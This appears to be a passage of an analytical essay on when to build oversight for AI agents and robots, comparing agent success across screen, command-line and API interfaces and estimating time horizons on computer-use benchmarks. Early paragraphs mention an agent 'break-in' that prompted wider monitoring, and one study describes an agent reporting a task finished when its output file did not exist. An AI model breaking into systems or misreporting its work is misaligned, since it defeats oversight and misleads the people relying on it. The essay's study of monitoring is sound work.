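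The argument depends on lead times. If oversight for household robots takes a year to build and test, and the robots become capable of serious harm in eight months, they will be poorly supervised for four months. To avoid this, developers have to start work a year before the robots become dangerous, when the robots still look incompetent.

Nobody can predict well when agents will be as capable using screens as using direct commands. The trend in Aggarwal and Welleck's older results put parity in mid-2027, but their newer tests, which used different tasks, already show it. A company that had planned its screen monitoring around that trend could start monitoring too late.

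The summer's incidents add to the case. OpenAI had a working monitor and years of experience with coding agents, yet it extended full coverage to evaluations only after a break-in, even though the extension involved the same models and much the same commands. Extending oversight to a robot would take longer, since the monitor would have to interpret video and forces, and the hardware might need to change. Robots can also injure people, which is harder to undo than deleting files that have a backup.

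However, work on monitoring robots takes time away from monitoring agents that can already break into companies, while robots still failed at most of the tasks in RoboColosseum. A monitor designed for today's robots may also be useless for later ones, especially if general models that write code replace specialised robot models, as some of the autumn's results suggest they might.

It is best to start with inexpensive measures that any robot will need. A manufacturer can log every command, limit the robot's speed and force, and put the stop control out of the agent's reach. These measures help with clumsy robots as well as capable ones. The simulated robot in *HomeLoop* that turned off the stove while a resident was cooking did so because it misjudged the situation, not because it was too capable.

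Laboratory equipment is a model for this. Zhu and Cai suggest that a laboratory agent limited to approved procedures and physical interlocks may be more trustworthy than an agent that has unrestricted access to networks and credentials, even if the second agent's job seems less dangerous. Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard already has a place for each device's safety limits. But Zhu and Cai stress that hardware limits and supervision depend on how each laboratory sets up the equipment, and that a common driver doesn't show that a device is safe to leave unattended.

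A company that attaches its controls to permissions is already partly prepared for robots. The spending limit on its card, for example, will still apply if a robot one day uses the card. But a robot that is allowed in the kitchen can knock a pan of hot oil off the stove without any further permission, so checks on movement have to work on the motion itself, within a fraction of a second.

### What the laws attach to

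American state laws on frontier AI mostly regulate the developer, so they are closest to the first proposal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protects whistleblowers and generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, a risk that few other laws address.

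New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The public can't learn from a safety framework alone what share of a company's agents is monitored. The Illinois audits could answer part of GovAI's objection if auditors can test the monitors and publish what they find.

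Rules for vehicles and machines apply to the device instead. US road safety regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, and the European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks before selling it. These rules apply whether the software came from a large AI company or a small robotics firm. They were written with physical injury in mind, so early oversight of robots can build on them, but they do little to address an agent that misuses a machine that is working properly.

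Suppose a small biotechnology company connects a large developer's model to its laboratory instruments, gives it an account with a chemical supplier and lets it run overnight. The state laws cover the developer, and the machine rules cover the manufacturer of the instruments. The biotechnology company chose the agent's permissions and is the only one of the three that can see all of the agent's orders. It is subject to ordinary legal liability and any applicable laboratory rules, but neither the state laws nor the machine rules require it to monitor the agent.

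## What happens when only the interface changes

The case for monitoring software work first is stronger if terminals and APIs themselves make agents more capable. We can't tell from scores on separate benchmarks whether they do, because benchmarks with different interfaces usually also differ in their tasks, the computer's starting state, the checks that decide whether the agent succeeded, and the actions the agent may take.

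Giving both agents the same tasks doesn't fully isolate the effect of the interface. If the job is to format slides, the screen agent may start with the presentation already open while the terminal agent has to find the file.

The checks used to score tasks can also favour one interface. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (May 2026) reports an experiment with coding agents on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the OSWorld desktop benchmark. Codex with GPT-5.5 initially passed 54.0% of the tasks from the command line, compared with 78.7% for the same model through the screen. After an audit, the command-line score rose to 71.8%. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 rose from 49.9% to 68.5%, compared with 78.0% through the screen. Most of the apparent gap therefore seems to have come from the scoring, although an audit of the screen agents might have raised their scores as well.

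Checks that read the state of the screen can't grade a command agent, so Gu and colleagues left one phone benchmark that uses them out of their comparison. Checks that read a program's files and settings avoid this problem, and they also seem to be more accurate than a language model that judges screenshots. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods with human graders on 120 runs. The file and settings checks agreed with the human graders on 113 runs, and the language model agreed with them on 95.

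Finally, the names of the interfaces hide important differences in what agents can do in them. One "command-line agent" may be free to write any program, while another can use only a fixed list of commands.

### 440 tasks by screen and by command

In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to control all four factors. They assembled 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs, including the audio editor Audacity, the diagram editor draw.io, the 3D design program FreeCAD and the office suite LibreOffice. The screen agents and the command agents received the same instructions and starting states, and the same code checked their results. The researchers adapted tasks from OpenComputer, rewriting its step-by-step menu instructions to describe only the outcome, and removed tasks that made sense in only one interface.

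The two kinds of agent couldn't be given identical actions, so each was limited to those of its own interface. Screen agents received screenshots and could only click, drag, scroll, type and use keyboard shortcuts. Command agents had to use "skills", ready-made commands for each program from a project called CLI-Anything. They could use the shell to find and run skills and to read files, but not to change a file directly. If no skill could do the job, the agent had to declare the task infeasible. Zhou and colleagues set these limits in the prompts, so the limits held only if the agents followed them.

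| Model | Passed by screen | Passed by command | Average time by screen | Average time by command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 456 s | 254 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | 346 s | 249 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | 245 s | 209 s |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2% | not tested | 188 s |

The best screen agent beat the best command agent by 11 points, even though the command agent had the newer model. When the same model used both interfaces, it scored 24 to 35 points higher with the screen. Taken alone, these figures would suggest that language models are much better with a mouse than with commands, the reverse of the usual ranking.

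Results varied a lot by type of work, more so with commands than with the screen. GPT-5.5 using commands passed 100% of the game-development tasks but only 9.8% of the graphics-debugging ones, while GPT-5.4 using the screen scored between 42.9% and 88.2%. Commands did better than the screen in 3D design (67.3% against 46.9%) and documents (64.1% against 51.3%), but much worse in web browsing (35.3% against 88.2%) and audio (42.9% against 73.5%).

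Command agents also did slightly better than screen agents in visual design. In one of the draw.io tasks, the agent had to make a four-page diagram of a software system. The first page needed boxes for a client, a gateway and a backend, joined by two connectors. The other three pages needed nine more labelled boxes, such as "OrderService" and "UsersDB". Every command agent passed by running skills that created and renamed the pages, added the boxes and connectors, then inspected the diagram's structure. The screen agents had to place and label each box by hand, and they all failed because they ran out of steps with much of the diagram missing. An agent can build a draw.io diagram without seeing it because the file is mostly a list of shapes, labels and connections.

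An Audacity task had the opposite result. The agent had to add a track with four chapter labels to an audiobook. Every screen agent did this through the normal menus, and every command agent failed, because the skills couldn't reliably save a label track in the project file.

### Why the agents failed

Zhou and colleagues read 80 failed runs by the best agent of each kind and assigned each one a main cause. For the command agent, 93.8% of the failures came from skills that were missing or didn't work as documented. In one FreeCAD task, for example, the agent had to relabel four objects, but the skill crashed because it read FreeCAD's file as if it were in the skill's own format. The agent found no other command that could change the labels, so it declared the task infeasible.

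The screen agent's failures were more varied. In 61.3% of them, it carried out a procedure wrongly, for instance by doing steps in the wrong order or stopping too early. In the other 38.7%, it couldn't find the right menu or control. One task was to add three labels to a recording and export them as a text file. The agent made the labels, opened an export window and reported that it had finished, but the text file did not exist.

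To test whether the screen agent simply didn't know the procedures, Zhou and colleagues rewrote the instructions for 176 tasks to spell out the menus, confirmations and order of steps. GPT-5.4's success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, which is one more task, but its average time fell from 397 seconds to 315. Knowing the steps evidently saves time, but the agent still has to click the right things and keep track of where it is.

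Some of the command agent's failures are debatable. In another FreeCAD task, the agent had to add a sphere and change its label to "Planet". FreeCAD's menus give a new sphere the internal name "Sphere", which stays the same when the label changes. The command agent used "Planet" as the internal name too, and failed because the check looked for an object named "Sphere". The instruction gave the object's type but not its internal name. A screen agent could pass without knowing that the name mattered, because the menus set it. Using the same check for both interfaces is an improvement, but the check can still favor one of them.

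### Filling in the missing commands

The failures point to gaps in coverage. To measure coverage, Zhou and colleagues went through every check in the benchmark's code and assessed whether a skill could reliably produce the required result. They found that one could for 37.6% of the checks.

GPT-5.5 passed 48.2% of the tasks using skills that covered only 37.6% of the checks. If a task had seven checks, about the average in OpenComputer, and each had an independent 37.6% chance of being covered, the skills would fully cover only about one task in a thousand. Coverage must therefore be uneven, with some programs and common operations well covered and others hardly at all. Zhou and colleagues also counted a skill as inadequate if it worked only in some cases, so the agent could still pass some checks counted as uncovered. Average coverage is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can do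 any particular task.

They then had Codex, running GPT-5.5, write or repair skills until every check was reachable, and test the skills against the checks themselves. GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3% with the repaired skills. It rose from 22.4% to 81.6% in note-taking and reference software and from 50% to 95% in Zoom, but stayed at 35.3% on web tasks. The agent passed three fewer document tasks and two fewer spreadsheet tasks, which could easily be chance.

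The 69.3% is an upper bound on what better skills would have achieved, because the skills were repaired using the test's own checks. The experiment gives a good idea of how much the agent lost to missing skills, but nobody yet knows whether developers could write equally complete skills without knowing what will be tested. Comparing the figure with the screen agent's 59.1% also doesn't show which interface is better, because GPT-5.5 used the repaired skills and GPT-5.4 used the screen, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test either model with the other interface. Even with skills that made it possible to pass every check, GPT-5.5 failed 31% of the tasks, so missing skills can't have been its only problem.

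In an earlier comparison, much of the difference between interfaces came from whether they offered the operations a task needed. *MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 201 tasks in ten open-source programs. It completed 70.7% with screen tools, 53.2% with operations offered through MCP, and 75.1% with both. Missing operations accounted for 48.4% of the MCP agent's failures. If it had completed all of those tasks, it would have scored about 76%, roughly the same as the agent with both interfaces.

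The MCPWorld screen agent could also run shell commands, so its 70.7% success rate doesn't reflect screen use alone. But a limit of five minutes per task caused 18.6% of its failures and none of the MCP agent's. On the 45 tasks that take a person more than about ten steps, the screen agent's success rate fell to 35.6%, compared with 40.0% for the MCP agent and 51.1% for the agent with both. The MCP agent's lead over the screen agent there is only two tasks, but it was 27 points behind on the shortest tasks, which fits the idea that direct operations help more as tasks get longer.

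### Letting agents write their own commands

An agent that can write programs doesn't depend on someone else's list of skills. Wei and colleagues compared screen and command interfaces on 343 tasks in 14 applications, leaving out applications that were unsuitable for commands. Their command agent also had CLI-Anything's skills, but it could write Bash and Python as well.

| Model | Interface | Success rate | Average time |
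|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Screen | 75.2% | 288 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Screen | 73.0% | 622 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Commands and scripts | 67.2% | 141 s |

Sonnet did 6 points better through the screen here, compared with 24 points better in Zhou and colleagues' study. Free scripting is probably the main reason for the smaller gap, since an agent that can write Python can often build an operation that a skill lacks. But the two studies used different tasks. The programs Wei and colleagues chose favoured the command agent, while instructions written around menus would have favoured the screen agent. The speed difference is harder to dispute, because the command agent took less than a quarter as long as the screen agent.

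Scripts can't do everything either. Gu and colleagues' command agents could also write scripts on phones, but people working with a language model found command-line solutions for only 101 of the 117 tasks in MobileWorld. The other 16 included tasks that depend on photographs or recordings, and a few that need information no public API provides, such as the total in a shopping cart. On the 101 tasks with command-line solutions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 60.1% by command, and the best screen agent that Gu and colleagues ran scored 38.1%. This 22-point gap is about two and a half times the gap on the full set, though the two agents still ran on different models.

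### Building a better text interface

*A Decade in a Day* tests more closely what makes a text interface good, because it changes only the interface and keeps the model, harness, tasks and checks the same. Its agents worked without a screen, by writing code that called each program's software development kit (SDK), the set of functions it provides to developers.

The experiment's first part used four releases of each of six programs, and two fairly cheap models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Both models did better with the newest release than with the oldest in all six programs. The largest gain was in QGIS, a mapping program, where Haiku's success rate rose from 33% to 65%. (A task counted as a success if any of three attempts passed.)

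One QGIS task was to colour a map of countries by GDP, in bands of equal width. In version 3.10, the agent had to work out eleven bands and assemble them through a long chain of poorly documented calls. It failed after 33 turns and 662,000 input tokens. Version 3.44 has an operation that creates all the bands from a single width, and the same agent succeeded in 11 turns with 36,000 tokens. QGIS's developers presumably added the operation for people, but agents benefited too.

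The second part introduced ANIS, a system that builds a text interface for a program that lacks a good one. ANIS searches the running program for operations and properties, and a language model writes a command for each. ANIS then runs each command, saves and reopens the file, and keeps the command only if the change persists. Where it can, it pairs a command that sets a value with one that reads the value back. ANIS can later combine a sequence of commands into one if the sequence appears in at least three requests and serves a common purpose. Building an interface takes 17 to 36 hours per program.

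The next comparison covered 368 tasks in eight programs:

| Text interface | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Tokens per task (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLI-Anything | 17.4% | 15.8% | 67,000 |
| The program's own SDK | 68.5% | 61.4% | 84,400 |
| ANIS, single commands | 72.3% | 64.9% | 22,600 |
| ANIS, with bundled commands | 74.5% | 67.4% | 21,200 |

DeepSeek's success rate differed by 57 points between the best and worst of these four interfaces. All four are text, so a general preference for text can't explain the gap. Missing commands accounted for 98.7% of the failures with CLI-Anything, which also supplied the skills for Zhou and colleagues' command agents. Zhou and colleagues were therefore comparing their screen agents with an unusually weak form of text interface.

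Compared with the SDK, which already covers nearly everything, ANIS raised the success rate by only a few points and mainly saved tokens. It did worse than the SDK on FreeCAD, where DeepSeek's success rate fell from 96.8% to 77.4%. Some FreeCAD operations work only when other objects are already in place, and ANIS couldn't always recreate those conditions when it tested its commands.

Reading the result mattered more than bundling. When the experimenters told DeepSeek not to use the commands that read values back, its success rate fell from 72.3% to 60.3%, and in spreadsheets it fell by 30 points. In one Blender task, the agent had to turn a chair to face a table. Without the reading commands, it rotated the chair by 180 degrees and was told the command had succeeded, but the chair still faced the wrong way. With them, it checked the chair's original direction and turned it correctly. A person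 looking at the screen would notice the mistake immediately, but a text interface gives the agent this feedback only if its designers include it.

Both models did better overall with ANIS's newly generated commands than with the SDKs, even though neither could have trained on those commands and some of the SDKs have been public for years. This also counts against a simple version of the training view, in which agents are best with whatever they saw most in training. But both models have had plenty of practice with commands in general, which may be enough to explain the result. Giving agents the official SDK documentation didn't help much, and three of the four models tested did slightly worse with it.

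### The same tools in two formats

In *MCP vs. CLI*, Hou, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI generated a matching command for each MCP tool in two simulated businesses, so that both formats covered the same operations and ran them on the same server. They wrote 50 long tasks, most of which need 50 to 100 tool calls. A language model graded the runs against criteria written by people.

With Claude Opus 4.6, the better format depended on the task. In the business with more than 30,000 records, where tasks involved a lot of searching, the agent's success rate was 17.7% with commands and 8.5% with MCP. In the smaller business, where it mostly looked up and changed particular records, the rate was 7.3% with commands and 11.8% with MCP.

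With Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, most of the difference disappeared. Hou and colleagues report the average cost of a run and the cost per solved task, and dividing the first by the second gives roughly the success rate. Opus 4.8 succeeded in about 15% of runs with MCP and 14% with commands, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 14% and 16%. With rates this low, random variation could hide a modest advantage for either format, but there's no sign of the large effects found with the older model.

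An experiment with GPT-5.4 suggests why. With reasoning switched off, the model's rate of errors in building queries was 36% when it used MCP and 23% when it used commands. Switching reasoning on lowered the rate with MCP to 16%. Commands compensated for mistakes that a more capable model makes less often. The remaining failures were mostly in planning and in finding all the relevant information.

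The format still affected cost, and in opposite directions for the two newer models. Opus 4.8 cost $18.90 per solved task with MCP and $25.10 with commands, while GPT-5.5 cost $25.20 with MCP and $12.80 with commands. Hou and colleagues think the harness caused the reversal. Claude Code, which ran Opus, saves large MCP results to a file, while the OpenAI harness that ran GPT-5.5 kept sending them back to the model in later calls. Testing only one of these harnesses would have given a misleading picture of which format is cheaper.

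### One text interface, two harnesses

The harness can affect success as well as cost. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, an agent has to work out the rules and goal of unfamiliar two-dimensional games without instructions. Its score depends on how efficiently it acts compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% in a "provider adapter" harness, at about $19,000.

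In the standard harness, the model carries forward only what it decides to write in its notes. The provider adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its models to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and to condense the conversation when it gets long.

The two best scores also came from different reasoning-effort settings, so comparing them slightly understates the interface's effect. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8% in the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. At the "low" setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%.

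OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest moves. The model could see what it had recently done but not why, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Both harnesses presented the games as text, so neither visual grounding nor clicking contributed to the difference.

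A harness effect this large can easily be mistaken for progress in the model itself. The results table on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 99.9% for Astra beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the foundation's standard harness, but Astra ran in OpenAI's own, as a footnote explains. In the standard harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over Sol but 37 points smaller than the one in the table.

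ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses because the standard one compares models under the same conditions, while the adapter measures what a model can do with the tools its developer made for it. The leading models have since reached scores at or near the maximum. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%.

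### Dividing up the gap

The evidence is strongest for coverage. With the model and tasks held fixed, repairing the skills added 21 points in Zhou and colleagues' study, and replacing CLI-Anything with ANIS's single commands added 55 points for DeepSeek. Both changes replaced one text interface with another. Coverage also explains why screens have looked so good in some comparisons. A program's developers have already put nearly everything a user needs into its menus, while a volunteer or another AI agent may have written its text interface in a few days.

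A text interface by itself seems to have a fairly small effect on whether a strong model succeeds. When Aggarwal and Welleck tested Gemini with the same operations in both interfaces, the results differed by four points or less, but the test covered only visual tasks. None of these studies made an equally clean comparison on ordinary office work. Text has a clearer advantage in speed. Every model that Zhou and colleagues or Wei and colleagues tested in both interfaces was faster using commands, taking 15% to 77% less time. In Zhou and colleagues' study, some of that difference may come from agents giving up early when they found no suitable skill.

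The effect of training is harder to isolate. GPT-5.5 scored twice as high as GPT-5.4 with the same unrepaired skills, and Opus 4.8 was much less sensitive to format than Opus 4.6. Better models can evidently do more with a poor interface, but we can't tell from these results whether that came from practice with tools or better reasoning.

GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a small model trained to use screens, has a reported score of 52.3% on OSWorld-Verified but completed only 5.7% of OpenComputer's tasks. EvoCUA-8B, another screen specialist, fell from 46.1% to 10.9%, while GPT-5.4 fell only from 75.0% to 68.3%. The agents used screenshots and a mouse on both benchmarks. The small models' skills were probably tied to particular programs and kinds of task, as the training view would predict. OpenComputer may also be harder, which would lower weak models' scores most.

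The remaining factor is the harness, which added 45 points to Astra's score at the "high" setting, about as much as CUAWright gained on Odysseys, where the harness and the interface changed together. The harness may matter less for office tasks, which probably depend less on remembering earlier reasoning than puzzle games do. But Zhou and colleagues ran their command agents in Codex and Claude Code and their screen agents in a separate screenshot loop, so some of GPT-5.4's 35-point advantage on the screen could come from the harness. We can't tell how much from their results.

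## How far apart the domains are and whether the lag is closing

Controlled comparisons give agents the same task through two interfaces, but in practice the work differs by interface. Programmers use terminals, while accountants and administrators mostly use screens. In early 2025, agents were much better at programming than at screen work. They have since outscored people on that year's main screen benchmark, but they still fail most long office tasks. By a rough calculation, agents are still about a year and a half to two years behind in screen work compared with software work.

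### The gap in 2025

The baseline is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025. Without running new experiments, METR took published scores for many leading models on nine existing benchmarks, estimated how long the tasks take people, and calculated the time horizon each score implied.

METR needs results for individual tasks, or at least for separate groups of easy and hard ones, to fit its usual curve. Some leaderboards, including OSWorld's, listed only one percentage for the whole benchmark, which isn't enough to estimate both the horizon and how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For these benchmarks, METR assumed the average steepness from its own software tasks, where each doubling of task length divides an agent's odds of success by about 1.8.

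Suppose every task takes a person four minutes and the agent completes 36% of them. Its odds of success are 0.36 to 0.64, about 1.8 times worse than even. Halving the task length would make the odds even, so the agent's horizon is two minutes.

METR found time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics and science questions, doubling every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on OSWorld and WebArena, the two benchmarks of computer and web use. If the software horizon is 100 minutes, a typical 50-fold gap puts the horizon for computer and web use at about two minutes. But the shorter horizons were doubling about as fast as the longer ones.

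One possible cause of the lag was inaccurate mouse clicks, to which OSWorld traced 75% of the failures it examined. But as METR pointed out, agents on WebArena also lagged, even though they received the text of each page as well as a picture of it. Trouble with images and coordinates therefore can't be the whole explanation.

METR tested its shortcut on its own software tasks, for which it had full results. The shortcut's horizons were within a factor of two of the originals, and usually within 25%. METR still warned that any single benchmark's result was noisy. The method can be very inaccurate when a horizon is far from the typical task length, and the leaderboards mixed results from different harnesses. METR also expected benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same domain, because developers can cheaply run and score benchmark tasks and so train models on similar ones.

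Time horizons don't suit every domain. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Accuracy depends so weakly on video length that a time horizon would mean very little.

### From a ratio to a delay

A fiftyfold gap sounds enormous, but horizons grow exponentially, so a lagging domain can cover it in a few years. If R is the ratio between two horizons and D is the time that one doubling takes, then

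delay = D × log₂ R

If the leading domain is ahead by a factor of 50, the lagging domain needs about 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50) to reach the leader's present level. That takes about 23 months at four months per doubling, the pace of software since 2024, and more than 39 months at seven months per doubling, the average pace since 2019. METR described screen use as about two years behind, which fits the faster pace. The exact ratio matters less than the pace. With four-month doublings, a 40-fold gap is a delay of 21 months and a 100-fold gap is a delay of 27 months.

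If horizons in both domains keep doubling at the same rate, the ratio between them will stay at 50. Horizons on screen tasks will catch up only if they double faster than those on software tasks. METR didn't know whether domains with short horizons would catch up or stagnate, because it had very few examples.

Self-driving was falling further behind software tasks. METR estimated that Tesla's driving software improved by about 0.6 doublings a year, compared with three for software tasks. At those rates, the ratio between them would grow about fivefold each year. However, METR used an entirely different method for the driving data, and one company's cars are weak evidence about physical control in general. Robot control may be improving much faster, at least in simulation. Vonk (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* that Anthropic's score for simulated robotics rose from 27.6% to 64.9%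 between two Claude models released about two months apart.

### Two-minute tasks

In 2024, the best model in the original OSWorld study completed 12.2% of the tasks and people completed 72.4%, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026). Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the officially verified results on the revised benchmark. The table below includes only models that worked from screenshots, without code or a text outline of the screen.

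| Date of result | Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

Holo3, a fairly small model specialised for screens, had scored well above the human figure by April. The comparison is approximate because the human figure comes from the original tasks. The highest score on the leaderboard, 90.2%, belongs to an agent that can also run code.

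Some of the progress depends on how many steps the agent is allowed. Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the tasks with a limit of 15 steps and 62.9% with a limit of 100. Taking 100 actions to finish a two-minute job is much less of a burden for an agent than for a person.

By June 2026, agents' scores on screen and terminal benchmarks looked similar. R&D World (2026) listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified, which tests screen use, and 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified and 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

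This doesn't show that the lag had closed, because the median OSWorld task takes a person only about two minutes. Terminal benchmarks have also become harder. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI reports 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 52.6% for Claude Opus 5.

### Tasks of an hour and a half

OSWorld 2.0 is a better test than the original OSWorld of whether screen agents have caught up, because its median workflow takes a person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as the original's median task. When it launched in June 2026, the best strict score was 20.6%, by Opus 4.8.

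Agents succeeded much less often on longer workflows. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the workflows that take people less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any that take longer. Human time is an imperfect guide to difficulty, since some workflows that people find easy remained hard for the agents.

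Higher scores also cost more. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the workflows at about $25 each, while Opus 4.8 spent about $72 each to reach 20.6%. Step limits affected scores even more than they had on the short tasks. With 150 steps, Opus 4.7 earned a partial score of 20.3%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), compared with 49.1% with 500. It typically needed about 318 steps, so the 150-step limit stopped many runs well before the end.

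Newer models have done better, but developers report their results in different ways. Epoch AI charts the strict score, while OpenAI published partial scores for GPT-6 Astra. The two scores can rank models differently. At launch, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 (49.5% to 48.9%), but Opus completed more workflows in full (18.2% to 13.0%).

In its comparison, OpenAI reported newer partial scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but gave no strict score for Astra. These scores come from a later version of the benchmark and cover a subset of the workflows that runs without internet access, so they aren't directly comparable with Opus 4.8's 54.8% at launch. OpenAI also estimated that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol.

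Claude Opus 5's reported strict score is 31.4%. The website Tabbit reproduces a table from the release of Claude Fable 5.1 that appears to give strict scores of 41.7% for Fable 5.1, 39.6% for Opus 5 and 36.1% for Fable 5. According to OpenAI, Anthropic modified the tasks and grading in its system card for Fable 5.1, which may be why Opus 5 scores eight points higher there. Even on the higher figures, the best of these agents fails more than half of the workflows.

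### Where the steps go wrong

Scores on finished tasks don't show what the agent did wrong along the way. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines every step. The researchers and their contractors at Nvidia's data vendor divided 305 screen tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, which the agent has to complete in order. People spent more than 5,000 hours labelling each step of a set of recorded runs. A model then judged new runs. When the researchers compared the model's judgments with the human labels, the two agreed 94.1% of the time on whether the agent had completed a subgoal, close to the 95.6% agreement between two people.

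The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent completed every feasible subgoal, and the share of its clicks, drags and keyboard actions that made progress.

| Model | Tasks completed | Useful clicks | Useful drags and moves | Useful keyboard actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 89.0% | 73.9% | 92.9% |
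| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 39.0% | 24.2% | 78.2% |

MiniMax M3, an open model, scored 75.2% on the short tasks in OSWorld-Verified, but on longer tasks it still missed basic targets such as the button that closes a window. The strongest models rarely made such mistakes.

Comparing the two older Claude models gives a rough test of how much pointing accuracy still matters. From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, the share of drags and moves that were useful rose by 33 percentage points and the share of useful clicks by six, but the share of tasks completed rose by only one. The average number of steps fell from 99 to 67, so better pointing seems to have saved the agent time without letting it finish many more tasks. For the best models, inaccurate clicks are no longer the main reason for the lag, though they may have been in early 2025.

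Strong agents also wasted steps in other ways. Opus 5 once spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to its goal. Some tasks included an impossible subgoal, such as selecting a menu option that did not exist. Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on these subgoals, while Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 40.

Agents, especially those built on open models, had more trouble with unfamiliar systems than with less common applications. MiniMax M3 completed 40.2% of the tasks that used less common applications, but only 10.1% of those on unfamiliar versions of Linux or its desktop. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers have had little commercial reason to train agents on such systems, which fits the view that agents are most capable in the interfaces their developers trained them on.

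Opus 4.8's results on all three benchmarks show how its performance changes as tasks get longer. The OSWorld 2.0 score here is for runs with one action per step.

| Benchmark | Average steps per task | Tasks completed in full |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | about 30 | 83.4% |
| OSWorld-Pro | 67 | 77.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 191 | 18.5% |

The drop is larger than length alone would explain. If every step carried the same independent risk of ruining a task, an agent that completed 77.7% of 67-step tasks would complete about 49% of 191-step tasks, not 18.5%. The workflows in OSWorld 2.0 are also harder in other ways. In the reimbursement task, for example, the agent has to match receipts to bank charges, find an employee number in an old report, and change its plan when a new email arrives.

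### The lag in 2026

METR's page of current horizons still relies on the 2025 study for other domains, but METR's shortcut can give a rough update. The calculation below assumes that every task in a benchmark takes the median time and that each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 1.8. For the original OSWorld and OSWorld-Verified, it also divides the human time by people's 72.4% success rate, as METR does, which raises two minutes to about 2.8.

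| Agent | Benchmark and strict score | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, spring 2024 | OSWorld, 12.2% | 17 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026 | OSWorld-Verified, 83.4% | 18 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026 | OSWorld 2.0, 20.6% | 20 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | OSWorld 2.0 with Anthropic's changes, 41.7% | 65 minutes |

The close agreement between Opus 4.8's two results is partly luck, since the same calculation gives Fable 5 a horizon of 23 minutes on one benchmark and 50 on the other. But the growth is clear even with errors of that size. Horizons rose from 17 seconds to 18 minutes in 26 months, which is six doublings, or one about every four months. That is about the pace METR measured for software.

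Software horizons kept growing over the same period. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. METR introduced its 16-hour limit on reliable measurements in May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, so the software frontier had probably reached about that level. A 16-hour horizon is 48 times as long as Opus 4.8's 20 minutes on OSWorld 2.0, so the ratio had hardly changed from about 50 in early 2025.

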